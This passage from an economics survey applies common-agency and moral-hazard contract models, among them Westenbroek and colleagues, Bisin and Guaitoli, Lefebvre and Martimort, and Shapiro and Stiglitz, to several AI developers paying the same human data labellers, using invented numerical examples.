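Pay can also make tasks complementary even when doing one does not make the other easier. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which checks on the agent depend on earlier results. If the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as wealth rises, the principals coordinate their incentives and the agent treats the tasks as complementary ways of earning income. The principals must be able to coordinate their checks, which may be hard for developers with confidential projects.

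### Buyers who know little about the work

The example assumes that pay is linear and that the buyers know the cost of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that linear pay is the best form of contract even for a buyer who knows this cost, provided that a risk-averse worker adjusts effort continuously and can see results as they accumulate. They think this setting fits piece rates and commissions paid over a month or a quarter. More recent papers derive linear contracts by assuming that buyers know much less.

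In *Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (2022, final version 2024), Marku, Ocampo and Tondji study principals who each own one project and know only some of the actions their shared agent can take. For example, a developer might know that a labeller can check every citation by hand but not know what shortcuts the labeller could take. Each principal chooses the contract that gives it the highest worst-case payoff. Everyone is risk-neutral, the principals see the output of both projects, and the agent's total pay cannot be negative.

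Against any contract from its rival, a principal can do no better than to tie its own payoff to the agent's total pay in a straight line. Anything the agent does to earn more then also benefits the principal. In equilibrium, principal i pays

wᵢ = (1 − θᵢ)yᵢ − θᵢyⱼ − kᵢ,

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the outputs of its own and its rival's project, θᵢ is the share of total output it keeps, and kᵢ is a fixed transfer (not the cost link k). As in the example with pay on both tasks, each principal rewards its own project and penalises its rival's. The agent ends up with a fraction 1 − θ₁ − θ₂ of total output and has no reason to favour one project over the other.

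Marku and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists. They construct a function that rises whenever a principal gains by changing its share, so a pair of shares that maximises the function is an equilibrium. This avoids the difficulty that stopped Bernheim and Whinston from finding a general proof.

Competition lowers the agent's share, because a principal that takes more of the output ignores the effect on the other principal. Suppose the only known action produces $100 of output on average and costs the agent $25. Principals acting together would give the agent half the output. By the paper's formulas, two identical principals acting separately would give the agent 42 percent and keep 29 percent each. The total guaranteed surplus falls from $50 to about $41. Most of the loss falls on the agent, whose part drops from $25 to $17. The principals' combined part drops from $25 to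 $23.50.

This result depends on allowing one principal's payment to be negative as long as the total is not. If each payment must be at least zero, a principal that wants to dock pay for success on the rival's project must offer a fee large enough to dock, which makes it expensive for the principal to take a larger share of output. The agent then keeps more than under a joint contract, and competition produces a higher total surplus than collusion. With no limit on negative pay, the outcome is fully efficient, as in the general theory with a risk-neutral labeller.

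Marku and colleagues also consider principals who can base pay only on the output of their own project, which is closer to confidential labelling. Each principal's best contract is then a simple share of that output, and the share is larger when the agent would give up more earnings elsewhere. The principals are bidding for the agent's attention, as in the example with own-task pay. Marku and colleagues compare them with home sellers, who pay an estate agent a share of the sale price without explicitly rewarding the agent for turning down other clients. The theorem describes each principal's best response but does not prove that an equilibrium exists.

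### Linear contracts and equilibrium

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (April 2026) instead assumes that principals know the average result of each level of effort on each task, but not how results vary around that average. For example, a developer might know that careful work scores 90 percent on golden questions on average, but not how often a careful labeller scores far below that.

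The paper considers affine contracts, which pay a fixed amount plus a constant rate on each measure. Expected pay then depends only on average results, so uncertainty about the noise does not affect it. The paper proves that for any set of contracts the principals might offer, some set of affine contracts gives every principal a worst-case payoff at least as good.

These affine contracts need not be an equilibrium, because even after a change that benefits every developer, one of them may want to change its contract again. The paper's separate proof that an equilibrium exists assumes homogeneous costs, meaning that multiplying the effort on every task by the same factor multiplies the total cost by a fixed power of that factor. The two-task example meets this condition, since doubling both efforts quadruples the cost.

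In that example, for any value of k, the paper's formula gives a total rate of 0.33 on each task, compared with 0.50 for a joint buyer. Each separate developer pays 0.67 on its own task and −0.33 on its rival's. The rates do not depend on R, because the worker in this model is risk-neutral. Separate developers achieve 56 percent of the surplus possible if they could observe effort, and a joint buyer achieves 75 percent.

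The negative rates limit how far this existence result applies to labelling. The proof starts from rates that are zero or above, but its formula gives a negative rate on the rival's task here. The equilibrium therefore requires each developer to observe the worker's results on the rival's task and deduct pay when they are good. The result does not show that competing offers will reach an equilibrium when each developer pays only for its own task.

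### Buyers who gain when a rival does worse

Developers may also care about each other's results because their models compete, which the continuous-time model of Mastrolia and Ren allows for. In it, an agent works on several projects over a fixed period. Each project's output drifts upwards with effort and fluctuates randomly, and each principal can base the agent's pay on all the outputs. Mastrolia and Ren prove that an equilibrium exists for risk-neutral principals under technical conditions. They first solve a single equation for the principals' combined payoff, then divide the solution among the principals.

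In their application with two principals, work on one project does not make work on the other harder or easier. Their simplest case therefore matches the k = 0 row of the table, both when the buyers act jointly and when each buyer pays on both tasks.

The model then adds a rivalry parameter γ, between 0 and 1, for each principal. Principal 1's payoff before wages is (1 + γ₁)x₁ − γ₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two principals' outputs, so a higher γ₁ means principal 1 cares more about being ahead. The agent works harder for the more competitive principal. If γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0, principal 1 gets three times as much effort as principal 2. If γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0, principal 2 gets none.

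The imbalance grows when chance events, such as a bad week, move a labeller's scores on both projects in the same direction. A contract that rewards one score and penalises the other then cancels out some of the noise, so penalising the rival's project becomes cheaper. With γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0 and R = 1, raising the correlation between the two projects' noise from 0 to 0.5 cuts principal 2's share of effort from a quarter to zero.

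## Models in which several buyers pay for the same data

A label is easy to copy, so several buyers may pay for the same one, whereas the multitask models assume that each buyer wants separate work. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019) study buyers who pay the same people for the same data and cannot see how much care went into it, in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*. Of the models covered here, theirs is the closest to the case of shared labellers. As in the general theory, each buyer would like the others to pay, but the labellers usually put in too much effort. The free-riding affects only who pays their fixed fees.

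### One buyer who compares labellers with each other

The model builds on one with a single buyer, which Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, designed for buyers who never learn the right answer. Suppose eleven labellers rate the same chatbot response for accuracy on a numerical scale, and the buyer uses the average. Each rating is the true score plus a random error, and a labeller who works harder makes smaller errors. The buyer doesn't know the true score, so it compares each labeller with the others. It pays labeller i

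cᵢ − dᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the labeller's rating, ŷ₋ᵢ is the rating that the other labellers' data predict (here, the average of the other ten), cᵢ is the fixed fee and dᵢ is a penalty rate. The penalty rate is the incentive rate of this model, since it sets how much pay rises as the squared distance falls.

On average, the squared distance equals the variance of the labeller's own error plus the variance of the prediction. The labeller controls only the first part, so their best level of effort is the same however hard the others work, which makes it a dominant strategy.

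In an invented example, a labeller's effort, e, is measured as the dollars needed to compensate for it, and the variance of the labeller's error is 1/(1 + e). The buyer's demand, v, is the amount it gains when the variance of one labeller's error falls by one unit, here $4. Given a penalty rate d, the labeller chooses e to minimise d/(1 + e) + e, which gives e = √d − 1. The buyer's best penalty rate is d = v = $4, so the labeller puts in $1 of effort and the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. The expected squared distance is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, so the expected penalty is $2.20. A fixed fee of $3.20 then leaves the labeller with $1, which just compensates for the effort.

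Cai and colleagues prove that a buyer using this kind of contract does as well as one that could dictate each labeller's effort and pay only for its cost. As in the general theory, the buyer loses nothing by being unable to observe effort, because the labellers are risk-neutral. So if several buyers use the same contracts and the outcome is worse, the loss must come from how the contracts interact.

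### Adding buyers

In Westenbroek and colleagues' model, M buyers offer these contracts to N labellers. Each labeller chooses one level of effort and sends the same rating to every buyer. Each buyer sets its own fixed fee and penalty rate for each labeller, and the labeller responds to the sum of the penalty rates. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, shows that a labeller has no reason to send any buyer a less accurate rating, because the effort has already been made and the change would only raise the expected penalty.

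A labeller's total expected pay must cover the cost of effort, and no single buyer's expected payment may be negative. The contracts a buyer can offer therefore depend on what the others offer. If effort costs $3 and the other buyers together pay $2 on average, a buyer must pay an average of at least $1 to keep the labeller, or $2 if the others pay only $1.

The model uses a generalised Nash equilibrium because each buyer's feasible contracts depend on the other buyers' contracts, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium assumes that each player has a fixed set of options. Under this concept, no buyer can do better by switching to another feasible contract. In any such equilibrium, labellers earn exactly the cost of their effort, because if a labeller earned more, some buyer could reduce its fee without losing the labeller.

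### Why the buyers ask for too much effort

Suppose three buyers each have a demand of $4. If they acted as one, they would set a total penalty rate of $12, and each labeller would put in √12 − 1 = $2.46 of effort. If they acted separately and each labeller's penalty depended only on that labeller's own errors, each buyer would set a rate of $4, and the total would still be $12. This matches the general theory's result for risk-neutral labellers.

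However, the penalties here also depend on other labellers' errors. When one labeller, Ana, takes more care, the average that the buyers use to judge each of her ten colleagues becomes more accurate, and her colleagues' penalties shrink. Ana's rating has a weight of one-tenth in that average, so if the variance of her error falls by one unit, the expected squared distance for each colleague falls by 0.01. At a rate of $4, the second and third buyers each pay every colleague 4 cents more, or 80 cents in total.

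The first buyer can now cut its own fees to the colleagues by 80 cents in total, because they are earning that much more from its rivals. Ana's extra care is therefore worth $4.80 to the first buyer, $4 in better data and 80 cents at its rivals' expense. (The first buyer's own penalties on the colleagues also shrink, but it can lower its fees to match.)

The other buyers have the same reason to raise their rates. If all three charge $4.80, the amount each can shift to its rivals grows to 96 cents, so the best rate becomes $4.96. The rates settle at $5, for a total of $15, and each labeller puts in $2.87 of effort, 17 percent more than the buyers would jointly want.

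In general, Westenbroek and colleagues show that a buyer's best penalty rate for a labeller is its own demand plus

Σ d′ξ,

summed over every other buyer and every other labeller. Here d′ is the penalty rate that the other buyer applies to the other labeller, and ξ measures how much the first labeller's errors add to the error in that buyer's prediction. When buyers estimate an average from N ratings, ξ is 1/(N − 1)². If the buyers are identical, the formula becomes d = v + d(M − 1)/(N − 1), and so

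d = v / (1 − (M − 1)/(N − 1)).

The next table applies this formula to three buyers with a demand of $4 each. Social cost is the buyers' total loss from the remaining errors plus the cost of the labellers' effort. Payments cancel out because one side's cost is the other's income. The efficient penalty rate is $4 and the efficient effort is $2.46 in every row.

| Ratings per response | Each buyer's penalty rate | Effort per labeller | Social cost above the minimum |
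|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no equilibrium | – | – |
| 4 | $12.00 | $5.00 | 18% |
| 5 | $8.00 | $3.90 | 7% |
| 11 | $5.00 | $2.87 | 0.7% |
| 101 | $4.08 | $2.50 | less than 0.01% |

With eleven ratings, 17 percent too much effort raises social cost by less than 1 percent, because the extra effort improves the data. With 101 ratings, the distortion almost disappears. Adding buyers increases the distortion. If ten buyers shared eleven labellers, each labeller would put in $19 of effort when $5.32 would be efficient, and social cost would be 80 percent above the minimum.

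### When buyers outnumber labellers

The table lists no equilibrium for three buyers and three ratings because none exists. Each labeller's rating makes up half of the average used to judge each of the other two, and a buyer can shift so much of the cost to its rivals that its best rate is always $4 above theirs. If the others charge $4, it should charge $8, and if they charge $8, it should charge $12. In this example, an equilibrium exists only if there are fewer buyers than labellers.

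Theorem 1 in Westenbroek and colleagues gives the general condition for a stable outcome. The buyers' responses to each other form a system of linear equations, which has a solution only if the increases shrink from one round to the next. (Mathematically, the matrix of ξ values must have a spectral radius below 1.) The condition does not depend on how much the buyers need good ratings, provided they need them enough to make some effort worthwhile.

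The theorem assumes that labellers can always work harder. Theorem 2 covers labellers with a maximum effort and finds that an equilibrium always exists. If three buyers share three labellers who can each put in at most $5 of effort, the buyers push them to that limit, which is twice the efficient level, and social cost is 18 percent above the minimum. Real labellers have a limit too, so the missing equilibrium in the table is best read as a sign that buyers may push them to it.

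The theorem also allows effort to differ between equilibria, because a labeller may reach the limit in some but not in others. With no limit, effort is the same in every equilibrium.

### Who pays the fixed fees

If the model with unlimited effort has an equilibrium, it has infinitely many, which differ only in how the buyers divide the fixed fees. In the example with three buyers and eleven labellers, each buyer's expected penalty on a labeller is $1.42, so the fees must add up to $7.13 to leave the labeller with $2.87. The buyers could pay $2.38 each, or one could pay $4.29 and the others $1.42 each, so that the others get the data for nothing on average. The labellers do the same work for the same total pay in both cases.

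As in Bernheim and Whinston's model, the buyer that pays for everything cannot gain by cutting its fee, because the labeller would then refuse the work.

Westenbroek and colleagues also consider markets in which each labeller works for only some of the buyers (Corollary 2). The equilibrium is unique and efficient if every labeller works for one buyer. If even one labeller works for two, and an equilibrium exists, there are infinitely many equilibria. The model takes the pattern of who works for whom as given, so it cannot explain why labellers would choose one buyer or several.

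Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets*, test two standard refinements for narrowing down a set of equilibria and find that neither selects a single division of the fees. They allow a wider class of contracts, in which the variable part of pay need not be a squared distance, and assume that each buyer's payoff falls by one dollar for every dollar it pays.

The first is variational equilibrium. A set of contracts is a variational equilibrium if no small feasible change would lower the sum of the buyers' costs, counting for each buyer only the effect of the change in its own contract. Moving a dollar of fees from one buyer to another leaves this sum unchanged, so if one division of the fees is an equilibrium, every other division with the same penalty rates is too.

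The second refinement, normalised equilibrium, requires the amounts that buyers would save if the labeller were willing to accept a dollar less to be in fixed proportions. But each buyer would save exactly one dollar, however small its share of the fee. If the required proportions are equal, every equilibrium in which each buyer's average payment is positive therefore satisfies the refinement.

Wadhwa and Dong conclude that changing the form of the contracts is unlikely to produce a unique equilibrium. Something outside the contracts, such as bargaining power or a cost-sharing rule, would have to determine how the developers divide the cost. The division affects what each developer pays, but in this model it has no effect on the quality of the labels.

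### How large the loss can be

Economists measure the loss from separate decisions by the price of anarchy, the ratio of social cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible social cost. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In the example with three buyers and eleven labellers, the ratio is about 1.007.

In Theorem 3, Westenbroek and colleagues prove that with unlimited effort, the ratio can equal 1 only if every ξ between different labellers is zero, so that no labeller's penalty depends on the quality of another's work. This condition never holds when buyers use linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and the table shows that it can be tiny.

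The price of anarchy can also be enormous. In the 2017 version, Westenbroek and colleagues give an example with two data sources and two buyers, who each fit a straight line through two points. As the points move closer together, the slope becomes harder to estimate, each source's report has more influence on how the buyers judge the other source, and the price of anarchy grows without limit. The example uses the minimum number of sources needed to fit a line, and the result becomes extreme only when the two points nearly coincide.

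In the model, a buyer may care about its rivals' errors as well as its own. Better data then helps a buyer less, because its rivals receive the same data. Suppose each of the three buyers loses a quarter as much from a rival's improvement as it gains from an equal improvement of its own. Each buyer has two rivals, so its demand falls from $4 to $2. With eleven labellers, equilibrium effort falls from $2.87 to $1.74.

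Effort of $1.74 is still too much by the measure in Westenbroek and colleagues, because efficient effort also falls, to $1.45. That measure counts the losses developers suffer when a rival's model improves, but the people who use the models benefit from the improvement. If those losses are left out, efficient effort is still $2.46, and $1.74 is too little. So if developers compete closely, sharing labels can weaken incentives in a way that matters to the public, even though the buyers as a group would prefer still less effort.

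### Selling data that already exists

Non-rival data can prevent a stable outcome even when nobody's effort is hidden. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies competition between sellers of finished datasets. In the model, buyers have fixed budgets and buy the data that gives them the most value per dollar.

One of their examples has two sellers. For instance, ten small buyers might have $1 each and value the first dataset ten times as much as the second, while a large buyer has $10 and wants only the first. The sellers undercut each other to win the small buyers' money. Once the first dataset costs less than $1, its seller can earn at most $11. Raising the price to $10 would bring in at least $19, with $10 from the large buyer and at least $9 that the small buyers have left after buying the second dataset. The undercutting then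 starts again.

A low price would eventually sell out the stock of an ordinary good, but a seller of data can serve every buyer at once. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that some data markets have no stable prices, even if sellers ignore any price change that would raise their revenue by less than 36 percent. In their simulations based on news data, however, prices always settled, which suggests that such instability may be uncommon.

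Competition can also produce several equilibria that differ in more than the division of fees. *Non-competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi, 2019) models companies that buy personal data from consumers and sell it to other firms. If several companies offer high prices, consumers sell the same data to all of them, and competition to resell it drives down the resale price. Companies therefore have little reason to bid for data that a rival already has. One equilibrium is a monopoly, and equilibria with more concentrated data leave companies better off and consumers worse off. Consumers in this model do not choose how much care to take, but if vendors resold labels in the same way, a second vendor might do little to raise labellers' pay.

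### How well the model fits labelling

Like the general theory, this model applies only when several buyers receive the same label, as when a vendor sells one set of ratings to several developers. Even then, a large workforce does not guarantee a small distortion, because the N in the formula is the number of ratings used to judge each person on a response. If a project employs thousands of labellers, but only three rate each response and the buyers compare each rating with the other two, N is three. More care by one labeller then affects the pay of only two colleagues per response, but it affects each of them much more than it would if there were ten. A buyer that predicts each rating from a statistical model fitted to thousands of others would be much closer to the bottom row of the table.

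Golden questions remove the distortion if each buyer judges labellers only by them, because no labeller's pay then depends on a colleague's care and every ξ between labellers is zero. In the example, each buyer then sets a rate of $4 and effort is efficient. For cases in which the buyer learns one true value, Cai and colleagues suggest the related method of adding that value to the data as a report with no error. The repeated comparisons that Liu and colleagues propose would also keep a labeller's pay from depending on a colleague's care, because they compare labellers only with themselves. None of these methods determines how the buyers divide the fixed fees.

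The assumption that labellers are risk-neutral matters more. In the example with three buyers and eleven labellers, if the buyers split the fee equally and errors follow a normal distribution, a labeller would owe the buyers money on about one response in five. Few people would accept such a contract for a large share of their income. If labellers dislike risk, the buyers again free-ride on one another, as in the general theory, and effort falls. That effect depends on the number of buyers and the cost of risk, and it does not fade as each response gets more ratings. With many ratings, labellers are therefore more likely to put in too little effort than too much.

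The upward pressure on effort also requires buyers to know a good deal about each other. A buyer can shift costs to its rivals only if it realises that its labellers are earning more elsewhere and cuts its own fees in response. Westenbroek and colleagues assume that every buyer knows how effort affects each labeller's accuracy and how its rivals analyse the data, though they acknowledge that competing companies are unlikely to share their methods. If contracts are confidential, developers might never learn that they could cut their fees.

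The model also assumes that labellers can choose how hard to work but cannot invent an answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a broker collects data from contributors, sells it to many buyers and passes on the revenue. Contributors can fabricate data, and the broker can detect this only by comparing different contributors' reports.

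This rules out the dominant strategies that Cai and colleagues found. If nobody else collects data, a contributor can make up numbers without penalty because the broker has nothing real to compare them with. Chen and colleagues prove that no useful scheme can make honest work the best choice whatever the others do. A scheme can at most produce an equilibrium in which each contributor is honest because the others are. Labellers face a similar temptation if they can all agree with each other by always choosing the longer response.

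Chen and colleagues' scheme needs only two contributors. The one with the lowest costs collects nearly all the data, and the one with the next lowest collects a single data point as a check. If a data point costs the first contributor $1 and the second $3, the total cost is only $2 more than if the first collected everything, and no scheme could do better in equilibrium. The buyers do not compete over incentives because the broker sets the contributors' pay. But the model assumes that buyers do not act strategically and that the broker knows what the data is worth to them, so it does not show how a broker would get rival developers to pay their share.

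A labelling vendor holds a similar position. If developers pay the vendor and the vendor alone pays the labellers, each labeller faces only one contract for the shared data, and the vendor is the agent with several principals. Its hidden effort is the care it takes in choosing and checking labellers. The number of vendors then replaces the number of ratings in the formula, and there may be only a few vendors to compare. Even two developers who bought ratings of the same responses from the same two vendors, and judged each vendor by how far its ratings were from the other's, would have too few vendors for an equilibrium with unlimited effort.

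## Models with hidden contracts, no negative pay, or the option to work elsewhere

Developers usually keep their labelling contracts confidential, labellers do not pay developers for poor work, and a developer's harshest penalty is often to stop sending tasks. Most of the models above assume otherwise. Under more realistic assumptions, developers can weaken each other's incentives in further ways.

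### Contracts that other buyers cannot see

Secrecy makes no difference in the linear examples where each buyer pays according to its own measure. It matters more when one company can profit by undoing the incentives another provides. *Moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts* (Bisin and Guaitoli, 2004) studies this problem in markets for insurance and unsecured loans. Customers can hold contracts with several sellers, no seller can see the others' contracts, and new sellers can enter freely. Everyone can see whether a customer's income is high or low, but not whether the customer made an effort to keep it high.

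In an invented example, a labeller earns $1,000 in a month when the work passes an audit and $200 when it fails. Careful work passes nine times in ten, and careless work four times in ten. The labeller is risk-averse (with logarithmic utility) and finds careful work as unpleasant as losing 39 percent of income. Without insurance, the labeller works carefully because failing the audit costs $800.

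An insurer that knew it was the only one could offer some protection without destroying this incentive. It would collect $18 after a pass and pay out $161 after a failure, which covers its costs if the labeller stays careful. But another insurer can offer to replace the remaining risk with a guaranteed $610 a month. This is what a careless labeller with the original policy would earn on average, so the newcomer breaks even. The labeller accepts and stops taking care. The original insurer then loses about $90 a month and withdraws. Once insurers expect carelessness, the best they can offer is a guaranteed $520. The labeller slightly prefers this to careful work without insurance, although average earnings from the work have fallen from $920 to $520.

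Bisin and Guaitoli prove that when the action is costly enough, nobody takes it in the only equilibrium. This can happen even if customers would take the action if they had no insurance, and would also take it if they had a single exclusive policy.

If care in the example is only as unpleasant as losing 26 percent of income, careful work can survive, but it depends on contracts that nobody takes up, which economists call latent contracts. Suppose the labeller holds policies from several insurers and is only just willing to stay careful. A newcomer could try to win business by offering a little more cover at a lower price. To prevent this, other insurers keep open an offer of extra cover, priced to break even on careless labellers. Anyone who bought the newcomer's policy would then do best to take the extra cover too and stop being careful. The newcomer would lose money because it set its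 price for careful labellers, so it stays out.

Latent contracts keep newcomers out, so the active insurers make profits despite free entry. In the example with many insurers, labellers give up 23 cents after a pass for each dollar of cover after a failure, about twice the 11 cents insurers need to break even. Labellers also hold several policies at once and would be just as happy with one fewer, so an insurer cannot raise its price as a lone insurer would. Bisin and Guaitoli see a similar pattern in US credit cards, where households held more than seven cards on average and issuers' profits were several times those usual in banking.

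They also argued that a planner who could see neither effort nor customers' other contracts could not improve on equilibria with the costly action. Attar and Chassagnon (2009), in *On moral hazard and nonexclusive contracts*, showed that this is not always true. In the counterexample in the working-paper version, Attar and Chassagnon (2006), only one insurer is active, and the latent contracts are so cheap that their sellers would lose money if anyone bought them. These low prices make it more tempting to buy extra cover and stop taking care, so customers must bear more risk to stay careful. A planner could make them better off by providing more insurance.

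Unlike an insurer, a developer needs the work done. Tommasi and Weinschelbaum (2004), in *Principal-Agent Contracts under the Threat of Insurance*, study an employer whose worker can find outsiders willing to take on the contract's risk. An employer that still wants high effort offers steeper incentives than it otherwise would. In some versions of the model, the worker then trades away part of the risk and the employer loses nothing. In others, high effort becomes more expensive, and the employer may settle for less effort.

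With the odds in the labelling example, if workers dislike taking care as much as losing 26 percent of their income, a developer facing many such outsiders would have to pay 2.1 times as much for a pass as for a failure, instead of 1.8 times. If they dislike it as much as losing 39 percent, the outsiders raise the required ratio from 2.7 to 5.3. Above about 42 percent, no ratio is high enough to get workers to take care.

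This danger arises only if an outsider can see how the labeller performed for the developer, so it is more plausible with a public score on a shared platform than with a confidential audit. Labellers can still partly insure themselves, for example by working extra hours for another buyer after losing a bonus.

### Why several buyers are harder to analyse

With a single buyer, economists can use the revelation principle. The buyer can achieve the results of any complicated scheme by asking the labeller for any private information, under terms that make honesty the labeller's best choice. Economists therefore need to study only schemes of this kind.

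The revelation principle fails with several buyers because the labeller knows what each buyer has offered, and the contract it wants from one buyer depends on the others' offers (Pavan and Calzolari, 2010). A buyer could ask about its rivals' offers, but a rival's offer may itself depend on what the labeller reports about the first buyer's offer, and so on without end.

The usual solution is to let each buyer offer a menu of contracts from which the labeller picks one. The menu may need to include latent contracts. Most of the models above allow each buyer only a single take-it-or-leave-it contract, so they may miss some equilibria. Attar, Piaser and Porteiro (2007), in *A note on Common Agency models of moral hazard*, find "very weak support" for this restriction when several buyers share one worker. But Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2011), in *Competing Mechanism Games of Moral Hazard*,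 give a rationale for simple contracts when there are several buyers and several workers.

Secrecy can also limit what buyers achieve. Han and Xiong (2023), in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, consider buyers who keep some freedom to choose their terms after hearing from the worker. This freedom can make new outcomes possible, including some that are better for everyone, but only if the offers or the worker's messages are public.

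None of these results shows that buyers who share a labeller will fail to reach an equilibrium. Roger Myerson's classic 1982 example of non-existence has two principals who each deal with their own agent, so it is not a case of common agency. According to *Existence of Equilibrium Mechanisms in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems with Interacting Teams* (Roberson, 2026), equilibrium can fail to exist because a change in one principal's scheme may abruptly change which schemes the other can use. Myerson's example also assumes that agents always respond as their own principal prefers. It does not settle the cases that Bernheim and Whinston's existence theorems left open.

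### Labellers who cannot be made to pay

In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) study interest groups that pay a policy-maker to get a reform passed. The policy-maker's hidden effort raises the chance of success, everyone is indifferent to risk, and the policy-maker can accept some offers and refuse others. The model can also describe developers who pay a labeller when a batch of work passes a check.

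Suppose two developers each gain $50 if a batch passes and nothing if it fails. If the labeller works hard enough to give the batch a chance e of passing, the effort costs the labeller e²/0.018 dollars, so a 45 percent chance costs $11.25 and a 90 percent chance costs $45. The efficient level is 90 percent, where the cost of a little more care equals what it adds to the developers' combined expected gain.

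Lefebvre and Martimort prove that every equilibrium is efficient if payments can be negative. Each developer passes on its whole $50 gain to the labeller and takes its profit as a fixed charge. The labeller therefore gets $100 more after a pass than after a failure, and chooses 90 percent. The charges add up to $45, so the labeller receives $55 after a pass and owes $45 after a failure.

The developers can divide the charges in many ways, but each must keep at least the $11.25 it would earn as the only buyer. A developer could end up with less in the general theory, where the labeller must accept both offers or neither. Letting the labeller refuse one buyer narrows the possible divisions without changing effort.

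A labeller who owed $45 for a failed batch could refuse to pay, so Lefebvre and Martimort also study the case in which no payment can be negative. The developers can then motivate the labeller only with a bonus for passing. The bonus must be high enough to make the last, most tiresome bit of care worthwhile, but the labeller also earns it for the easier care that came before. A $50 bonus leads to a 45 percent chance of passing. The labeller earns $22.50 on average for effort that costs $11.25, and keeps the difference, which is called a moral hazard rent.

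This rent makes careful work expensive even for a single buyer. A developer that adds a dollar to its bonus must pay it on every batch that passes, including those that would have passed anyway. Two developers acting as one would offer a total bonus of $50. When they act separately, they free-ride on each other's bonuses, and each offers $16.67 in the unique equilibrium.

| | Extra pay for a pass | Chance of passing | Labeller's rent | Developers' combined profit |
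|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative payments allowed | $100.00 | 90% | $0 | $45.00 |
| No negative payments, joint | $50.00 | 45% | $11.25 | $22.50 |
| No negative payments, separate | $33.33 | 30% | $5.00 | $20.00 |

When pay cannot be negative, the labeller is better off if the developers act jointly. If they act separately, the developers lose $2.50 and the labeller loses $6.25.

The result also depends on how the gains are divided. If one developer gains $80 from a pass and the other gains $20, the larger one pays a $40 bonus, the smaller one pays nothing, and the chance of passing is 36 percent. With two developers and these costs, the smaller one contributes only if its gain is more than half the larger one's. If ten developers gain $10 each, the chance of passing falls to 8 percent. A large developer that pays most of the bonus may therefore get better work than a group of equal developers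 with the same total gain.

The model assumes that labellers have nothing better to do with their time, so it exaggerates the problem for people with good alternatives. A labeller who could earn $45 elsewhere would accept $100 for a pass and nothing for a failure, and would still choose 90 percent. Efficient pay would then never be negative, but the developers would agree to it only if even a failed batch were worth something to them. The ban on negative pay therefore matters most for labellers with poor alternatives. Good alternatives weaken incentives when a buyer relies on the threat of dismissal.

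### Losing the work as a penalty

A labeller who risks dismissal for careless work has a reason to be careful if

detection probability × weeks of lost work × (weekly pay − alternative earnings) > gain from shirking.

Suppose that cutting corners for a week saves a labeller effort worth $100, and that the buyer notices one time in ten. A labeller who is caught is dismissed and loses 20 weeks of work at $800 a week. If the labeller can earn $700 a week elsewhere, cutting corners costs $200 on average (0.1 × 20 × $100), so the threat of dismissal deters it. If a rival's new project raises alternative earnings to $780 a week, the expected cost falls to $40 and the threat no longer deters it, even though the first buyer has changed nothing. To make the threat effective again, the first buyer would have to pay more than $830 a week or catch careless work more than one time in four.

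Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, extend this reasoning to a whole labour market. Workers choose between shirking and an effort that costs them e. Employers catch shirkers at a rate q and dismiss them, jobs end for other reasons at a rate b, and unemployed workers find new jobs at a rate a. If r is the interest rate and u₀ is income while unemployed, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

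w = u₀ + e + e(a + b + r)/q.

This wage rises as new jobs become easier to find. If dismissed workers could start an equally good job at once, no wage would be high enough to prevent shirking.

A second buyer can therefore weaken the threat of dismissal by shortening the time a labeller goes without good work. In the example, suppose the project would end anyway after 20 weeks on average, and finding an equally good one takes five weeks on average. Dismissal then costs the labeller only about four weeks of the difference in pay. Even with alternative earnings of just $700 in the meantime, the expected cost of cutting corners falls from $200 to $40. A project that is about to end has the same problem, because labellers will soon lose the work however careful they are.

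A labeller who works for two buyers still faces the penalty if the second buyer has no spare tasks, because losing the first job then means losing the income from those hours.

One buyer can make its work worth keeping by paying more than the others, but this advantage disappears if they all raise pay. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the higher wages then lead employers to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers a reason to keep their jobs. Each employer ignores how its own hiring makes it easier for workers dismissed elsewhere to find a new job. If employers also choose how closely to monitor, and output is proportional to employment, the market has both too much monitoring and too much employment. The same could happen if labelling buyers kept adding checks because the threat of dismissal was weak.

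A deposit that labellers forfeit for careless work would strengthen their incentive to be careful without higher pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that workers may not have the money, and that an employer could falsely report shirking to keep it. A buyer that withholds part of a labeller's pay until the end of a project could cheat in the same way. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) note that the threat of dismissal also relies on an unwritten promise to keep employing people who perform well. Labellers who do not expect a buyer to keep that promise have little reason to fear losing the work.

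### A reputation shared across platforms

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so the next employer learns nothing about a worker from a dismissal. This would change if labelling platforms shared a record of dismissals. Suppose a dismissal then reduced the labeller's earnings elsewhere from $780 to $600 a week. Cutting corners would cost the labeller $400 on average instead of $40, and the first buyer's threat of dismissal would again deter it. A rival's well-paid project would now strengthen the first buyer's incentives, because careless work for one buyer would put the income from both at risk.

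Shapiro and Stiglitz expect reputation to be a weaker incentive for workers whom employers already consider below average, since they have less to lose. Credit markets provide some indirect evidence on the effect of shared records. Bisin and Guaitoli cite a comparison of countries in which default rates were about twice as high where lenders' systems for sharing information were new or only partly developed, though those countries may differ in other ways.

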